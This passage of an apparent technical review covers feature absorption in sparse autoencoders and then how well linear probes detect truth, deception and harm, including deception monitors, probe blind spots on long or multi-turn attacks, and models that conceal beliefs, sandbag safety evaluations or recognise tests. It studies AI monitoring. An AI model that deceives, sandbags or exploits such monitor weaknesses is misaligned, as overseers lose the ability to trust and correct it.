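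Reading the texts on which a feature is most active shows what it responds to, but doesn't reveal which examples of a concept it misses. A feature whose top twenty texts are all about birds may still be inactive whenever a text mentions sparrows.

A search can also find a concept divided among several features, which is called feature splitting. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with an uppercase "L" together covered the concept "starts with L". Chanin and colleagues counted a concept as split if adding another feature to the probe raised its F1 by more than 0.03. Splitting is fairly harmless, because a researcher who finds all the parts can combine them.

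### The missing word "short"

Another feature in the same family of SAEs looked like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It did not activate on the token "short", although the probe classified that token correctly and the model could name its first letter. A feature for variants of the word "short" activated instead.

The "short" feature's dictionary vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature was about five times as active as the main feature usually is, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues set its coefficient to zero, the model's preference for the correct letter dropped sharply. When they first removed the probe direction from the feature, setting it to zero had no significant effect. The "short" feature had therefore replaced the main feature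 as the source of the information that "short" starts with S. They named this effect "feature absorption".

### Why training favours absorption

SAE training penalises two things, the error in reconstructing the activation and the total size of the coefficients. Suppose a model adds a direction b to its activation for every bird and a perpendicular direction s for sparrows, both of length 1. The activation for a sparrow is then b + s, and an SAE can reproduce it exactly in two ways:

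| | "Bird" coefficient | "Sparrow" coefficient | "Sparrow" dictionary vector | Sparsity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 1 | 1 | s | 2 |
| Absorption | 0 | 1 | b + s | 1 |

Absorption halves the sparsity penalty on sparrows without adding any error. The "bird" feature still has to be active on birds that have no feature of their own, so it comes to mean "bird other than a sparrow".

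Chanin and colleagues proved that training also favours every step towards this solution. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The encoder vector for "bird" is b − δs and the one for "sparrow" is s. The dictionary vectors are b and s + δb. On a sparrow, the coefficients are

bird: (b − δs)·(b + s) = 1 − δ

sparrow: s·(b + s) = 1

and the reconstruction is (1 − δ)b + s + δb = b + s, which is exact for any δ. On other birds, only the "bird" feature is active, with a coefficient of 1. If p is the share of activations with a sparrow and q the share with another bird, the average sparsity cost is

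p(2 − δ) + q

This falls steadily as δ rises. With 1% sparrows and 4% other birds, it drops from 0.06 to 0.05.

In the proof, the "sparrow" dictionary vector can grow longer as it absorbs "bird", but many SAEs keep all dictionary vectors at length 1. In those SAEs, the coefficient for a sparrow must rise to √2, so absorption still lowers the penalty, but from 2 to 1.41 rather than to 1. SAEs that allow a fixed number of active features have no such penalty, but absorption frees a place for another feature, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in these SAEs too.

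The proof also assumes that each concept's strength is constant and that the narrow concept never occurs without the broad one. In small artificial datasets that relaxed these assumptions, absorption was often partial. When the strength of the broad concept varied, its feature was active alongside the narrow one, but at 0.22 instead of 1. When the narrow concept occurred without the broad one 5% of the time, the broad feature was active at 0.67. A detector with a cut-off of 0.5 would therefore miss the members in the first dataset but catch them in the second.

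### Absorption rates in language models

To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main features for the letter activated. They counted such a token as absorbed if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

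Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2 2B and some for small Qwen and Llama models. It was more frequent in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Allowing more active features raised recall but lowered precision, and no SAE feature matched the F1 of the probes.

These rates are probably too low. The measure misses cases in which several features share the absorbed direction or the main feature is only weakened. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so changing the original token has little effect. On the other hand, first letters may not be representative of categories such as "bird", since a feature for a single word is an unusually good predictor of its spelling.

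### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same kind of hole in a category closer to an is-a relation. They trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 features, one feature was active on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature was not active on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own features.

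The remedy, Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, trains small and large dictionaries together. The smallest dictionary uses only the first features on the list, and each larger one adds more until the largest uses them all. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the dictionaries. Suppose "bird" is in the smallest dictionary and "sparrow" is only in a larger one. Turning off "bird" on sparrows then leaves the smallest dictionary with nothing to represent b + s, so its squared error rises from 1 to 2. This increase usually outweighs the reduction in the sparsity penalty.

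Bussmann and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where a child could occur only with its parent. In an ordinary SAE, parent features switched off when their children were active. In the Matryoshka SAE they stayed on, and the dictionary vectors closely matched the true ones. They then trained SAEs with 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using five nested dictionaries, of which the smallest had 2,048 features. With an average of 40 active features per token, the results were:

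| | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE also took about 50% longer to train, but removing nine tenths of the absorption is well worth the extra time. The reduction shows that most of the absorption came from the training objective rather than the model.

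However, the small dictionaries cause a different error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with too few features mixes related concepts together. Suppose a dictionary has room for one feature, and 20% of activations are b (birds other than sparrows) and 5% are b + s (sparrows). The vector with the lowest squared error is roughly b + 0.24s, because adding some of s reduces the error on sparrows more than it increases the error on other birds. In an experiment with these proportions, the learned feature contained about a quarter as much s as b. Larger dictionaries reduced this mixing in SAEs for Gemma and Llama models but never eliminated it, even with 65,536 features. Absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries, so changing the size reduces one error but increases the other. Adjusting how much each nested dictionary counts in training can balance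 the two errors.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, found that Matryoshka training leaves a milder form of absorption. They trained six kinds of SAE on representations of images. Even when a parent and child feature were both active, stronger activity in the child tended to go with weaker activity in the parent. A low cut-off would still detect a "birds" parent, but its strength would be a misleading measure of how clearly an image shows a bird. All but one kind of SAE produced hierarchies mostly limited to two levels. The exception was a type of Matryoshka SAE, in which "birds" had a child for chickens, which had children for roosters, hens and eggs. The "birds" feature also had angels below it, probably because of their wings.

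### Activation coverage is the inclusion hypothesis

To build such hierarchies, researchers need a way to tell which features are parents of which. Most use activation coverage, which restates the distributional inclusion hypothesis for features:

coverage(child → parent) = tokens on which both are active / tokens on which the child is active

This is WeedsPrec with tokens in place of contexts and every weight set to 1.

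This test fails under absorption. If the "sparrow" feature has fully absorbed "bird", the two are never active together, so coverage is zero even though "bird" is still the more general concept. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes absorption as turning a hierarchy into mutually exclusive features. A researcher who relies on coverage would therefore mistake a parent and child for siblings.

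*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) found that coverage also accepts false parents. One feature in an SAE for GPT-2 small was active on 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning. Its dictionary vector pointed roughly along the direction in which activations vary most, like features examined in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). Most of the rarer interpretable features had perfect coverage with it, so it qualified as their parent. Word-based inclusion measures similarly misclassified frequent words as general ones.

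Frequency alone doesn't fully explain this case, because a feature active on 20% of tokens should cover only about 20% of a child's tokens by chance. Dividing coverage by overall frequency would therefore still put this feature at five times chance, though far below a rarer, true parent. Part of the perfect coverage may also come from the use of a Tree SAE, which prevents a child from being active without its assigned parent.

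In another example, a feature for times, such as "today" and "morning", had perfect coverage of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat", although it was only weakly active on those words. Coverage ignores strength, just as WeedsPrec counts a context as shared after a single occurrence. ClarkeDE would penalise this pair. If the political feature has a strength of 5 on each of its tokens and the time feature has 0.1, coverage is 1 but ClarkeDE is 0.1/5 = 0.02. However, ClarkeDE requires the strengths of different features to be comparable, which they may not be. Cao and colleagues compared four versions of masked cosine similarity, an existing coverage-based method of finding parent-child pairs, and the version that ignored strength found the most valid pairs.

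### Adding similarity to coverage

Cao and colleagues instead added a condition about meaning. They trained a linear probe to detect when the child feature is active and took its direction, w, as the true direction of the child concept. If d(child) and d(parent) are the two dictionary vectors, the pair's score is

min(w·d(child), w·d(parent))

For a sparrow, w would be (b + s)/√2. With separate features for b and s, both inner products are 0.71, so the score is 0.71. For a very frequent feature whose vector is perpendicular to both b and s, the score is zero. The balAPinc measure made a similar correction for words.

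Similarity between feature directions can't replace coverage when identifying a feature's parent. The direction for the "Monday" feature was closer to a feature for "Mon" and "Poly" as number prefixes than to its true parent, the time feature. The prefix feature resembles the "Monday" feature because "Monday" starts with "Mon", but it doesn't cover the same uses.

A Tree SAE builds both conditions into training. It assigns each child feature to a parent and sets the child's coefficient to zero whenever the parent is inactive. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the upper levels must also reconstruct the activation without the lower ones. The method regularly moves unused children to parents that need more.

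On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations better, but they had more features that were never active. A larger share of their parent-child pairs also met both conditions, partly because the training method was designed to satisfy those conditions. The design can't completely rule out absorption. If the SAE has assigned a "sparrow" feature to another parent or to none, that feature can be active without "bird" and can still absorb the "bird" direction.

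Building a tree into an SAE doesn't guarantee that its features will form a hierarchy of concepts. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* describes an SAE in which each broad concept, such as "dog", has its own feature and a small separate SAE for its kinds, such as "corgi". When Grandien and colleagues trained this design on images, parent and child features were active together as intended, but the children were usually no more specific than their parents.

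Supervision can give the upper levels a definite meaning. *TaxoSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose upper levels learn from labelled categories. Its test asked a language model about 24 animals that had no feature of their own, four from each of six categories such as mammals. The category features identified the correct category for 63.9% of questions, compared with 26.0% for a method based on an unsupervised SAE and 16.7% for guessing. Half of the animals were categorised correctly almost every time. The errors were concentrated on a few animals, including the sparrow and the owl, and some were categorised wrongly almost every time. A researcher looking for a broad concept therefore needs to see the results for each member as well as the average.

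### HiPACE and the price of a feature

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked when an SAE should represent a whole family of concepts with a single parent feature. They also call this absorption, but here the parent replaces the children, the reverse of what happened in the first-letter experiments.

In their model, each child's vector is a shared parent direction v plus α times a direction of its own. All these directions have length 1 and are perpendicular. If k children are present, the activation is k times v plus α times each of their k individual directions. Let λ be the penalty for each active feature. The SAE has two options:

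- Use one feature for each child, which gives no error and costs λk.
- Use only the parent feature, which costs λ but leaves a squared error of α²k.

The costs are equal when λk = λ + α²k, which gives the boundary

λ = α²k / (k − 1)

With k = 3 and α = 0.5, the boundary is at a penalty of 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. At a penalty of 0.3, the loss is 0.9 with separate children and 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05 with the parent, so the children have the lower loss. At a penalty of 0.5, the parent has the lower loss, 1.25 compared with 1.5 for the children.

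The formula has no finite value for k = 1. A single child has a loss of λ, while the parent has a loss of λ + α², so the parent is never the better choice. This limits how far the result applies to is-a relations, because a token for a sparrow is not also a token for an owl. An activation may represent several birds if the text mentions them together, but for most tokens the theory gives no reason to expect a "bird" feature to replace the features for specific kinds of bird.

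Zhang and colleagues compared the formula with simulated data for 30 combinations of family size and α. The penalty at which the parent began to give the lower loss was always within 5.3% of the prediction. This mainly checks the arithmetic, because the simulation compared the same two losses as the formula. SAEs trained on such data provide a better test, and they closely matched the prediction in 12 of 16 cases. The four exceptions all had 16 children, and their dictionaries contained both parent and child features.

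For a real model, they used public SAEs for Pythia-160m and families of nouns from WordNet. They measured how well the dictionary matched the parent direction, minus how well it matched the child directions on average. Families with a higher estimated boundary should favour children more, so this gap should be smaller. These are the rank correlations between the boundary and the gap, after controlling for family size:

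| Layer | 50 families used to develop the measure | New families |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.68 | −0.61 (75 families) |
| 11 | −0.93 | −0.91 (41 families) |

The researchers fixed the method before scoring the new families, which makes the second column much stronger evidence than the first. They also replaced each family's children with words from other families 500 times, and none of these random groupings gave a correlation as strong as the real families did.

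This measure was the researchers' second attempt, though. They had preregistered a simpler one, based on how often members of a family share their most active feature. They predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower but got +0.41, which they attribute largely to family size. The later measure also calculated the parent direction differently at each layer. The method that worked at layer 6 did no better than random groupings at layer 11.

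The test on Pythia checks the order of the families but not the boundary itself. All families at a layer share one SAE, trained with a fixed number of active features rather than a penalty λ, so nobody observed a family crossing the boundary. For families of the same size, the estimated boundary depends mostly on how much the members differ, so the correlation might reflect the geometry of the model's activations as much as the trade-offs in SAE training. The random groupings make this less likely, but they did not match the real families in word frequency or depth in WordNet.

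In a steering test, adding the parent direction at layer 6 made words for the category slightly more likely, while random directions had almost no effect. But child directions had the same median effect as the parent direction, so the experiment cannot show that the model uses a separate direction for the broad concept.

### What a missing feature says about the model

If an SAE has no "bird" feature, or has one that ignores sparrows, the first check is whether a linear probe can recognise the birds that the SAE misses. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a single feature of a standard SAE can separate a concept from everything else if and only if one flat boundary can, and a linear probe learns such a boundary. If a probe trained without sparrows still recognises them, a suitable feature was possible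 but the SAE's training did not produce it.

The probe direction w can also help locate the missing information. Each active feature contributes a(d·w) to the reconstruction's inner product with w. In layers where their usual test does not work, Chanin and colleagues suggest comparing these contributions with h·w, the activation's own inner product with w. If h·w is 10 for a sparrow and the "sparrow" feature contributes 8 while "bird" contributes nothing, the "sparrow" feature has absorbed the concept. If several features contribute 2 each, the SAE has spread the concept over them. If the contributions add up to almost nothing, the SAE has failed to capture this part of the activation, perhaps because its dictionary is too small.

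A missing feature is more informative if probes fail in the same way. Suppose a probe trained on songbirds and birds of prey does not detect waterfowl at any layer, while a probe trained on waterfowl does. Suppose also that a Matryoshka SAE, whose smallest dictionary favours broad features, still has only separate features for these groups. The split then probably exists in the model's activations and is not caused by sparsity. Even so, the model may infer that ducks are birds only when a prompt requires it, so its answers to such questions are a separate test. There is good reason to think the model lacks the broad concept only if it also fails to treat ducks as birds in its answers.

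## Locating deception, harm and other safety concepts

Safety monitors need directions for broad concepts such as "deception" and "harm". As with "bird", a direction learned from some members of the category may fail on the rest. Researchers have tested this by training linear probes on one kind of falsehood, deception or harmful request and applying them to others. Some kinds share a direction, but others seem to need their own.

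### Truth in different kinds of statement

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark trained probes on simple true and false statements and reported that the resulting directions also worked on other subjects. In Llama 2, a probe trained on comparisons of numbers was 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether shared wording could explain this. A classifier trained only on the words of the same statements was 49% accurate, no better than guessing, so the transfer must come from the activations.

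These were all short factual statements. Transfer was much worse in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On science questions, commonsense questions and factual claims, the probes had an AUC between 0.39 and 0.66 across eight models (0.5 is chance). Classifiers fitted to each of these sets separately reached 0.61 to 0.96, so the activations contained the information, but in a different direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) also found that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and that instructing the model to judge correctness changes them.

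*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of statement and two kinds of lying in Llama 3.3 70B. The statements covered definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical conduct. In the first kind of lying, sycophantic lying, the model abandons its own answer to a science question to agree with the user. In the second, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as the lie because the user expects a false one.

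Probes trained on any of the first five kinds did well on the other four, but their AUC on the two kinds of lying was only about 0.55. A probe trained on all seven kinds together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist. But the joint probe is weak evidence for a general concept, because it was trained on examples of every kind, and a sum of seven separate directions, one for each kind, might also detect them all.

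The steering results fit this explanation, which Ying and colleagues also consider. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, directions specific to one kind slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. But the test used only factual questions, which favours directions trained on facts.

Ying and colleagues also looked for a measure of similarity between probes that would match how well they transfer. The ordinary cosine between two probes' directions accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer. A cosine that gives more weight to directions in which the test activations vary more accounted for 98%:

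cosine(w, v) = w·Σv / √[(w·Σw) × (v·Σv)]

Here Σ is the covariance of the test activations. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between them, this cosine is 99/101 ≈ 0.98, and the two probes will rank texts almost identically. The measure needs a probe for each kind of lie, so it cannot predict how a detector will handle a kind that nobody has collected yet.

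Further training can also change which kinds of falsehood a model represents similarly. Probes trained on statements had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70B model, but only 0.62 in the version trained as a chat assistant.

### Deception probes on unfamiliar deception

A probe for truth can miss deception that involves no false statement. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, instead trained a probe to distinguish between a model prompted to be honest and one prompted to be deceptive, using the same factual statements in both cases. Their tests included models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. They reported a recall of at least 96% at a cut-off meant to give 1% false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an error in the code that set the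 cut-off. After they corrected it, recall was 73.2%.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether each kind of deception needs its own probe. They replaced the general instruction with 16 specific ones, for kinds such as exaggeration, concealment and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten sets of responses from Gemma 2 9B. The general probe averaged an AUC of 0.689. The probe that did best on separate validation data averaged 0.721, and choosing the best specific probe for each test set gave an average of 0.797.

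Part of the last gain is luck, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the winning probes using the test results. When they instead picked a winner on half of a test set, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial data in which each set contained one known kind, the matching probe was among the top three in eight of 16 cases, compared with three expected by chance. The kinds therefore matter, but the match between probes and kinds is loose. Scores from six of the probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85, so the model may distinguish fewer kinds than the list contains.

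Cooney and colleagues tested a different change, from lies requested by a prompt to lies learned in training. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning revealed the belief. The table gives medians for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest answers that a detector accepts, so chance is 0.5.

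| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe still ranked many trained lies above honest answers, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. Training may not have caused the probe's failure, because it was also near chance when Cooney and colleagues prompted the original models to conceal the user's gender. It seems to fail on this kind of lie in general. The probe on "Did you lie?" reached 0.85 in the prompted version, so training probably did cause its decline.

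### Shortcuts in role-play and denials

Role-play is a near miss for deception, and it also exposes shortcuts in existing probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* used 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther. In the first test below, true answers follow an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones follow a persona prompt, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, both follow the persona prompt. In the third, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction, such as the use of square brackets, and the wrong answer obeys it. The table gives the AUC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B:

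| Training data of the probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | True answer breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive (Apollo) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| The same, plus true answers that break an instruction | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

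Most of the older probes had learned to detect obedience as well as truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar confusion between the true answer and the one the instruction calls for. The last probe's perfect score in the third test is unsurprising, because its training data contained the same conflict. Its score of 0.98 with the same persona prompt is more informative, because it had not been trained on personas. But removing known shortcuts is not always enough. In Gemma 4, the probe on "Did you lie?" passed the third test and two others for shortcuts almost perfectly, yet its AUC with the same persona prompt was 0.17.

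*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found a shortcut in the wording of the lies. In one part of Liars' Bench, a public collection of models' lies, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests have shown that it does. Of the 139 lies by Llama 3.3 70B, 125 are such denials. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge therefore detects lies with an AUC of 0.916, much as the second word alone scored well on BLESS.

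To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." On these replies, their main directions, derived from honest and deceptive role-play, did no better than random directions in Llama and Qwen. They derived another direction by contrasting 60 questions the model could answer with 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same denial. This direction separated the lies from the honest denials in two models, narrowly in a third and not in a fourth. In a wider comparison of six detectors, none found half of the lies in any model at cut-offs that flagged 1% of honest answers.

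### Harm and refusal

Models usually refuse requests that they identify as harmful, so a probe for harm may instead detect an upcoming refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing whether the model identifies the request as harmful.

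Other studies have measured the overlap between the harm and refusal directions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between them in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that the middle layers of a multilingual model detect harm in a way that is shared across languages. In that model, the change in activation that accompanies a refusal had a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer. Low cosines alone are weak evidence, since unrelated directions usually have them too. The steering results are better evidence that the model represents harm and refusal as separate concepts.

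It is less clear whether one direction covers all kinds of harm. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the signal for harmful intent is concentrated along one direction. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the dimensions in which activations vary most for different sets of prompts. The dimensions for two harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those for useful prompts. These findings are compatible because the first study also found that the harm direction is almost perpendicular to the main variation among harmless prompts. A comparison of the dimensions with the most variation could therefore easily miss it.

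*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) describes a way to separate general harm from its kinds. For each of 11 categories, it takes 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and calculates the average difference in activation, v(category). A mixed set of pairs gives the general vector, v(general). The part specific to a category is

v(category) − [v(category)·v(general) / |v(general)|²] v(general)

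If the category's vector is (3, 4) and the general one is (1, 0), the general part is (3, 0) and the specific part is (0, 4), so most of this category's vector lies outside the general direction. But the mixed set includes examples from every category, which makes each category look more general than it is. Leaving out the category being tested would make the test stricter.

Combining separate probes for many kinds of harm does not guarantee wider coverage either. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), one such combination correctly accepted most maths problems but generally had low accuracy on HarmBench, an unfamiliar set of harmful requests.

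### SAE features against plain probes

The evidence is mostly against the idea that probes built on SAE features rely less on accidental properties of the training texts. They might have done so because SAE training favours features that people can interpret. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained detectors for harmful intent and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. SAE-based probes did worse than linear probes on ordinary activations, and the team reduced its work on SAEs partly for this reason. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that logistic regression on activations also did better than a probe on SAE features in Apollo's deception tests.

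Accidental properties do not seem to be the main problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), removing features that looked unrelated to the concept improved results on unfamiliar data, but not nearly enough to make up for the earlier drop. Absorption could also play a part.

Other comparisons are mixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compares SAE features with linear probes for detecting whether a question is answerable. On familiar data, the best SAE features reached about 80% accuracy and the probes reached 90%. On unfamiliar data, the accuracy of both varied widely, and a few features matched the probes.

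*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a clear advantage for SAE features related to refusal over a linear probe. The test scores probes on how well they separate disguised harmful requests from plain ones, and the linear probe failed because it put both in the same class. That is a fair test for refusal, but a harm monitor should group the two together because both are harmful.

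### Probes that companies use

Probes for some broad concepts transfer well enough to be useful. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on artificial conversations to detect those in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. The probes had an average AUC above 0.91 on unseen real conversations.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) presents probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since deployed probes of this kind. The paper reports false alarms separately for ordinary requests and for near misses, such as a question about how a past breach happened. The first two columns show results for a linear probe that scores every token. One averages the scores, and the other takes the highest value of a moving average. The last column shows results for the design the researchers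 selected, which takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens.

| Error | Linear, average | Linear, highest moving average | Selected design |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 16.8% | 6.7% |
| False alarms: very long coding requests | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% |
| Missed attacks: short | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
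| Missed attacks: over several turns | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% |
| Missed attacks: in very long inputs | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% |

Averaging the token scores misses almost every attack in a long input because the harmless tokens dilute the high scores. If 50 tokens score 10 and 900,000 score 0, the average is about 0.0006. A detector can therefore fail even when its concept direction is adequate. All three probes were trained only on short inputs.

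Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* also use a probe as a first stage, which screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the full system uses one fortieth as much compute as an earlier one and refuses 0.05% of production traffic. The probe's threshold can be low because the second stage can correct its false alarms but not its misses. The 0.05% is an average over ordinary traffic, so it does not show how the system treats harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

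### A worked test for "deception"

The following procedure applies these lessons to a single concept. All the numbers in it are invented.

The researcher first lists five kinds of deception: false factual answers, false denials of knowledge, exaggeration, sycophantic agreement, and omission of a fact the user needs. The near misses are honest errors, fiction, role-play at the user's request, and openly declining to share a secret. The researcher pairs each deceptive response with an honest response to the same question, similar in length and style. The researcher also asks each question several times under a neutral prompt and keeps only those that the model consistently answers correctly.

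The probe trains on the first four kinds and their honest counterparts. Omission is the held-out kind. The researcher sets the cut-off so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary text, then trains a second classifier on the same examples using only their topic words. These are the shares that each one flags:

| Test examples | Probe | Topic words only |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of the four training kinds | 90% | 14% |
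| Omissions | 40% | 5% |
| Honest, complete answers to the same questions | 5% | 5% |
| Fiction | 35% | 6% |
| Role-play | 25% | 7% |
| Honest errors | 6% | 4% |
| Openly kept secrets | 8% | 6% |
| Ordinary text | 1% | 1% |

The drop from 90% to 40% comes from leaving omissions out of the training examples, not from training on a fifth fewer examples. When the researcher mixes all the deceptive examples, divides them into five random groups, and trains on four groups at a time, recall on the remaining group is 88%. The drop is also too large to be chance, because with 200 omissions the margin of error is about seven percentage points.

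Some of what the probe learned carries over to omissions. It flags 40% of them but only 5% of the honest answers to the same questions, and topic words cannot explain the difference. The probe is still too narrow, since it misses most omissions, and it is also too broad, since it flags fiction almost as often as it flags omissions. The simplest explanation is that it detects statements the model represents as untrue, which would include false answers, fiction and role-play, but not omissions or honest errors.

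Changing the cut-off will not fix this. Raising it until the probe flags only 5% of fiction would reduce recall to about 51% on the training kinds and 7% on omissions. Lowering it enough to find 80% of omissions would make the probe flag about 76% of fiction. These estimates assume that the scores in each group form bell curves of equal width.

Fiction can also cause most of the probe's alarms. Among 10,000 conversations with 100 omissions, 1,000 pieces of fiction and 8,900 ordinary exchanges, the probe would raise 40 correct alarms, 350 false alarms on fiction and 89 on ordinary text. Only 8% of its alarms would be correct. A researcher who measured false alarms only on ordinary text would expect 29%.

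The researcher next chooses prompts that often lead the model to deceive and subtracts the direction from its activations. False answers fall from 60% to 25%, but omissions fall only from 60% to 54%. Subtracting random directions of the same length reduces both to 57%. Subtracting the deception direction therefore reduces false answers but has little effect on omissions. Detection and control need not go together, as *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found for deception. The researcher should also check that the model can still write fiction and answer factual questions correctly.

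Calling this a "deception" direction would be wrong, but it is also too early to conclude that the model has no concept of deception. The researcher should train a probe on omissions alone. If it finds 90% of new omissions, the activations contain the information that this direction misses. The researcher could then train a new probe on all five kinds of deception, with fiction and role-play among the negative examples. Testing that probe requires a sixth kind, such as deliberately doing badly on an evaluation, and a near miss that was not in the training data. Holding out each kind in turn would show whether omission is an exception.

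### Where the analogy is weak

Researchers have no hierarchy for deception equivalent to WordNet, which gives them a shared, if imperfect, answer to whether a penguin is a bird. Natarajan and colleagues took their 16 kinds of deception from a book published in 1991, and a different list would give different results. Researchers also disagree about which statements are lies. If a prompt asks a model to pretend to be dishonest, Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie because it violates the user's expectation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even in role-play, so the false statement would be the lie. No probe can satisfy both definitions, so a probe's failure to transfer may sometimes be due to the labels rather than the model.

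Deception also depends on what the speaker believes and intends. "I do not know the answer" can be a lie or an honest reply, whereas a sparrow is a bird whatever the speaker thinks. Leaving out a fact may be deceptive, or it may only keep an answer short. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models trained to lie and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they claimed. One model, trained to believe that its user was female, assumed a male user 23% of the time in new situations. A probe that finds no lie in such a model may be correct, because the model may not believe that its claim is false. Confirming a hidden belief is a form of lie detection, so researchers can build reliable tests only from lies they can already expose some other way.

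Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to reduce covert behaviour in a joint study but found signs that the models recognised they were being tested. If deceptive examples come from more contrived scenarios than honest ones, a probe may learn to detect the scenario rather than the deception. Researchers can reduce this risk by making the honest examples equally contrived. If a model deceives only when it believes the situation is real, examples are much harder to collect, because the lies would occur in ordinary use, where nobody has labelled them.
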